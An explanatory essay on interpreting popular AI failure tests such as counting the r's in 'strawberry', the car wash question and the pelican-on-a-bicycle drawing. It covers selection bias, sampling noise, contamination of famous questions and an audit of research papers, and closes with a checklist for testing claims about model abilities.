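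Models miscount letters partly because they read text as tokens. Nothing in the token for "berry" shows that it contains two r's, so a model has to learn this from its training data. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) recommends asking the model to list the letters and then count the r's, which worked with the versions of GPT-4 available at the time. Once the letters are listed separately, the model doesn't have to recall how a token is spelled while it counts.

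However, tokens may not be the main cause. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that models made most of their mistakes on letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that the difficulty was in counting. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that had learned which letters "berry" contains, but not how many of each, would make the same mistakes.

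Models improved unevenly at counting letters. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models in November 2025 answered the original question correctly but still failed on slight variations, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. A month later, Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 was still answering "two". In Opper's *How many r are in strawberry?*, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered correctly. But some products still miscounted letters. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) describes Google's AI Overview finding p's in the word "Google".

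Another popular test in 2024 was to ask chatbots which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.9. The answer is 9.9, because it equals 9.90, but several leading chatbots chose 9.11. One plausible cause is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in other kinds of text, such as lists of software versions or the numbered sections of a manual. Later models, especially those with a reasoning mode, usually get it right. A good paired test would be to ask which software version is newer, 9.11 or 9.9. The right answer is then 9.11, so a model that always picks 9.9 would pass the original test but fail this one.

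### What a screenshot leaves out

chorrocks collected 89 replies to the car wash question from consumer apps between March and May 2026, recording the model and the thinking setting for each, which posts often leave out. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer word for word, ending with "walking is the clear winner". With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 were right. Someone who tried all four with thinking off might report four separate failures, but identical wording suggests that the replies had a common source, so they are closer to one failure seen four times.

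In late April, Mistral replaced the default model in its Le Chat app. The old model had answered correctly in two of its three modes, but the new one did so in none. Grok 4.3 failed in its default Auto mode but passed in its Fast and Expert modes.

However, most of these results come from one try per setting. If a model is right half the time, two tries will differ half the time, even if nothing about the model or its settings has changed. So some of the differences chorrocks found between modes or months may be luck.

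Hidden instructions are harder to check. GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft Copilot, and chorrocks attributes the difference to the product around the model. But the Copilot prompt also included an extra instruction to use "only your own reasoning", so the visible prompt had changed too. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* is better evidence that hidden instructions matter, because it used the same question throughout and changed only the system prompt.

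Even if a post includes all these details, we see it because someone chose to post it. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question that a model gets right 99% of the time. About 100 of them will get a wrong answer. If half of them post it, and one in 1,000 of the others posts a correct answer, readers will see about 50 failures and 10 successes. The model will seem to fail five times in six, when it fails once in 100.

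A much better model would still produce failures for people to post. If it were right 99.9% of the time, about ten of the 10,000 people would get a wrong answer. It would have to be right about 99.993% of the time to have even a 50% chance of no failures. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the failure rate from the existence of a screenshot.

People also select the questions. Someone may try 30 puzzles, find that the model solves 29, and post only the one it failed. Researchers sometimes select for failures deliberately. To build their test of impossible tasks, Wu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each draft. If it spotted the trap, another model rewrote the task to hide the trap better. In the final selection, they favored versions that had caused failures. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided only 54.8% of the traps. Scores on this test are useful for comparing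 models, but this one doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.7 gets nearly half of everyday questions wrong. Wu and colleagues say they didn't design the test to measure how often models fail in everyday use.

Selection can make a model look better as well. A company that announces a fixed failure has chosen which question to announce.

### Why a famous question stops being fair

Within hours of ChatGPT's announcement about "strawberry", users asked it to count the r's in "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google describes ChatGPT repeatedly answering "one", and TechRadar's reporter got "two". Both articles raise the possibility that OpenAI had fixed only the answer for "strawberry".

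OpenAI's model could have learned the answer to the strawberry question without a special rule, because thousands of people had discussed the question online and language models learn from such discussions. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, likewise thought the car wash question was no longer useful because "It's been learned". Whether a company adds the answer on purpose or the model picks it up from the internet, a correct reply no longer shows that the model can work it out.

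A model with web search can find the answer to a public test without having learned it in training. In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro picked "drive" and cited articles about the car wash test, including the observation that most AI models fail it. Grok's reply to TechRadar's reporter also mentioned that the question had become a popular test.

A failure on a famous question is still informative. If the answer appeared often in the training data and the model got it wrong anyway, lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation. A question's fame mainly makes it harder to interpret successes and comparisons over time.

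A famous test isn't necessarily a spoiled one. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and many people suspected that AI companies were training for this prompt. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) had seven models draw each of eight animals on each of six vehicles three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures. If companies had trained on the prompt, pelicans on bicycles should have looked better than the other pictures would predict.

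An AI judge ranked drawings of a pelican on a bicycle 42nd out of 48 combinations. The pairing may simply be hard to draw, so Castillo also adjusted for difficulty and checked each company's results for pelicans, bicycles and the two together. One of these 21 comparisons was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Willison (2026), who calls his own test "deeply unscientific", praised Castillo's work.

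The method could still have missed a boost of less than about 0.6 points on the judge's five-point scale. It also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model to draw all kinds of animals on vehicles, though that model would have learned something more general than the answer to one prompt.

### The same faults in academic papers

Researchers' tests may avoid these problems because their methods are published. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. They used an AI model to extract details from the papers, and two people checked a sample.

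Many of the papers tested models well behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap with Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. They compared the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

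The size of that gap depends heavily on an assumption about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyze gave the date of the test. For the rest, they generally assumed it took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so that figure may not hold for the rest. But the claim that papers lag behind the best models is much better supported than any particular estimate of the gap.

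Papers also often omitted the model's settings. Among those that tested a model capable of reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. Abstracts are short, but even among full texts, only 21.2% did. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their main model.

Small disadvantages can add up. If nine features of a test setup each independently cut a model's score by a tenth, the model would keep only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its original score. Real settings aren't independent, since longer reasoning can partly make up for a missing tool. The calculation shows why a paper that omits several settings is hard to interpret, but it doesn't measure how much any real paper underestimated its model.

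Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may not realize that the researchers tested a cheap model with reasoning turned off.

The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies. The newest model may also fail a task that an older model failed. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have used weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. So the audit is a reason to check an old negative result before relying on it, not to assume that a better model would reverse it.

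### What public tests do well

Because users select which results to post, posts are useless for estimating failure rates but good for finding failures. If a model fails on a question one time in 1,000, a company that asks it 20 times will probably never see the failure, but at least one of 10,000 users who ask it probably will. Users also ask things that benchmark designers don't think of, partly because benchmarks tend to contain problems that people find hard.

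The car wash question led researchers to a wider weakness, though most people who posted it had no evidence of one. Li and colleagues found that hiding the distance moved all seven models they examined toward driving, and that models had similar trouble with other errands where something has to be at the destination.

Public tests also show how a product works for the people who use it. An ordinary user types a question into the default app and reads the reply, without choosing the best model, turning on thinking mode or rewriting the prompt as an expert might. *The Carwash Test*, the methods page for chorrocks's experiment, defends single tries because many users and automated systems act on the first answer they get. That is a good reason to care about first answers, but the page goes too far when it adds that a system which fails such a question hasn't demonstrated reasoning, because several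 of the models it covers passed with thinking mode on.

### Checks before concluding "it cannot"

1. Make sure that the question has one right answer, and read the whole reply to confirm that the model got it wrong.
2. Find out the exact model, the date, the app and the thinking setting. If the post doesn't give them, try to reproduce the failure before drawing conclusions about any model.
3. Ask the same question in at least ten new chats and count the correct answers.
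4. Write several new questions that need the same ability, and don't use famous ones.
5. Change the fact that should reverse the answer, such as the purpose of the trip, and see whether the answer changes.
6. Turn on reasoning, provide any tools that the claim allows, and leave enough tokens for the model to finish.
7. If the model still fails, estimate how often a model with the ability would fail all these checks, since the failures are strong evidence only if that would be rare. Then name the model and settings in the conclusion. "This model, with thinking on, failed 48 of 50 new errand questions" is a claim that someone else can test.
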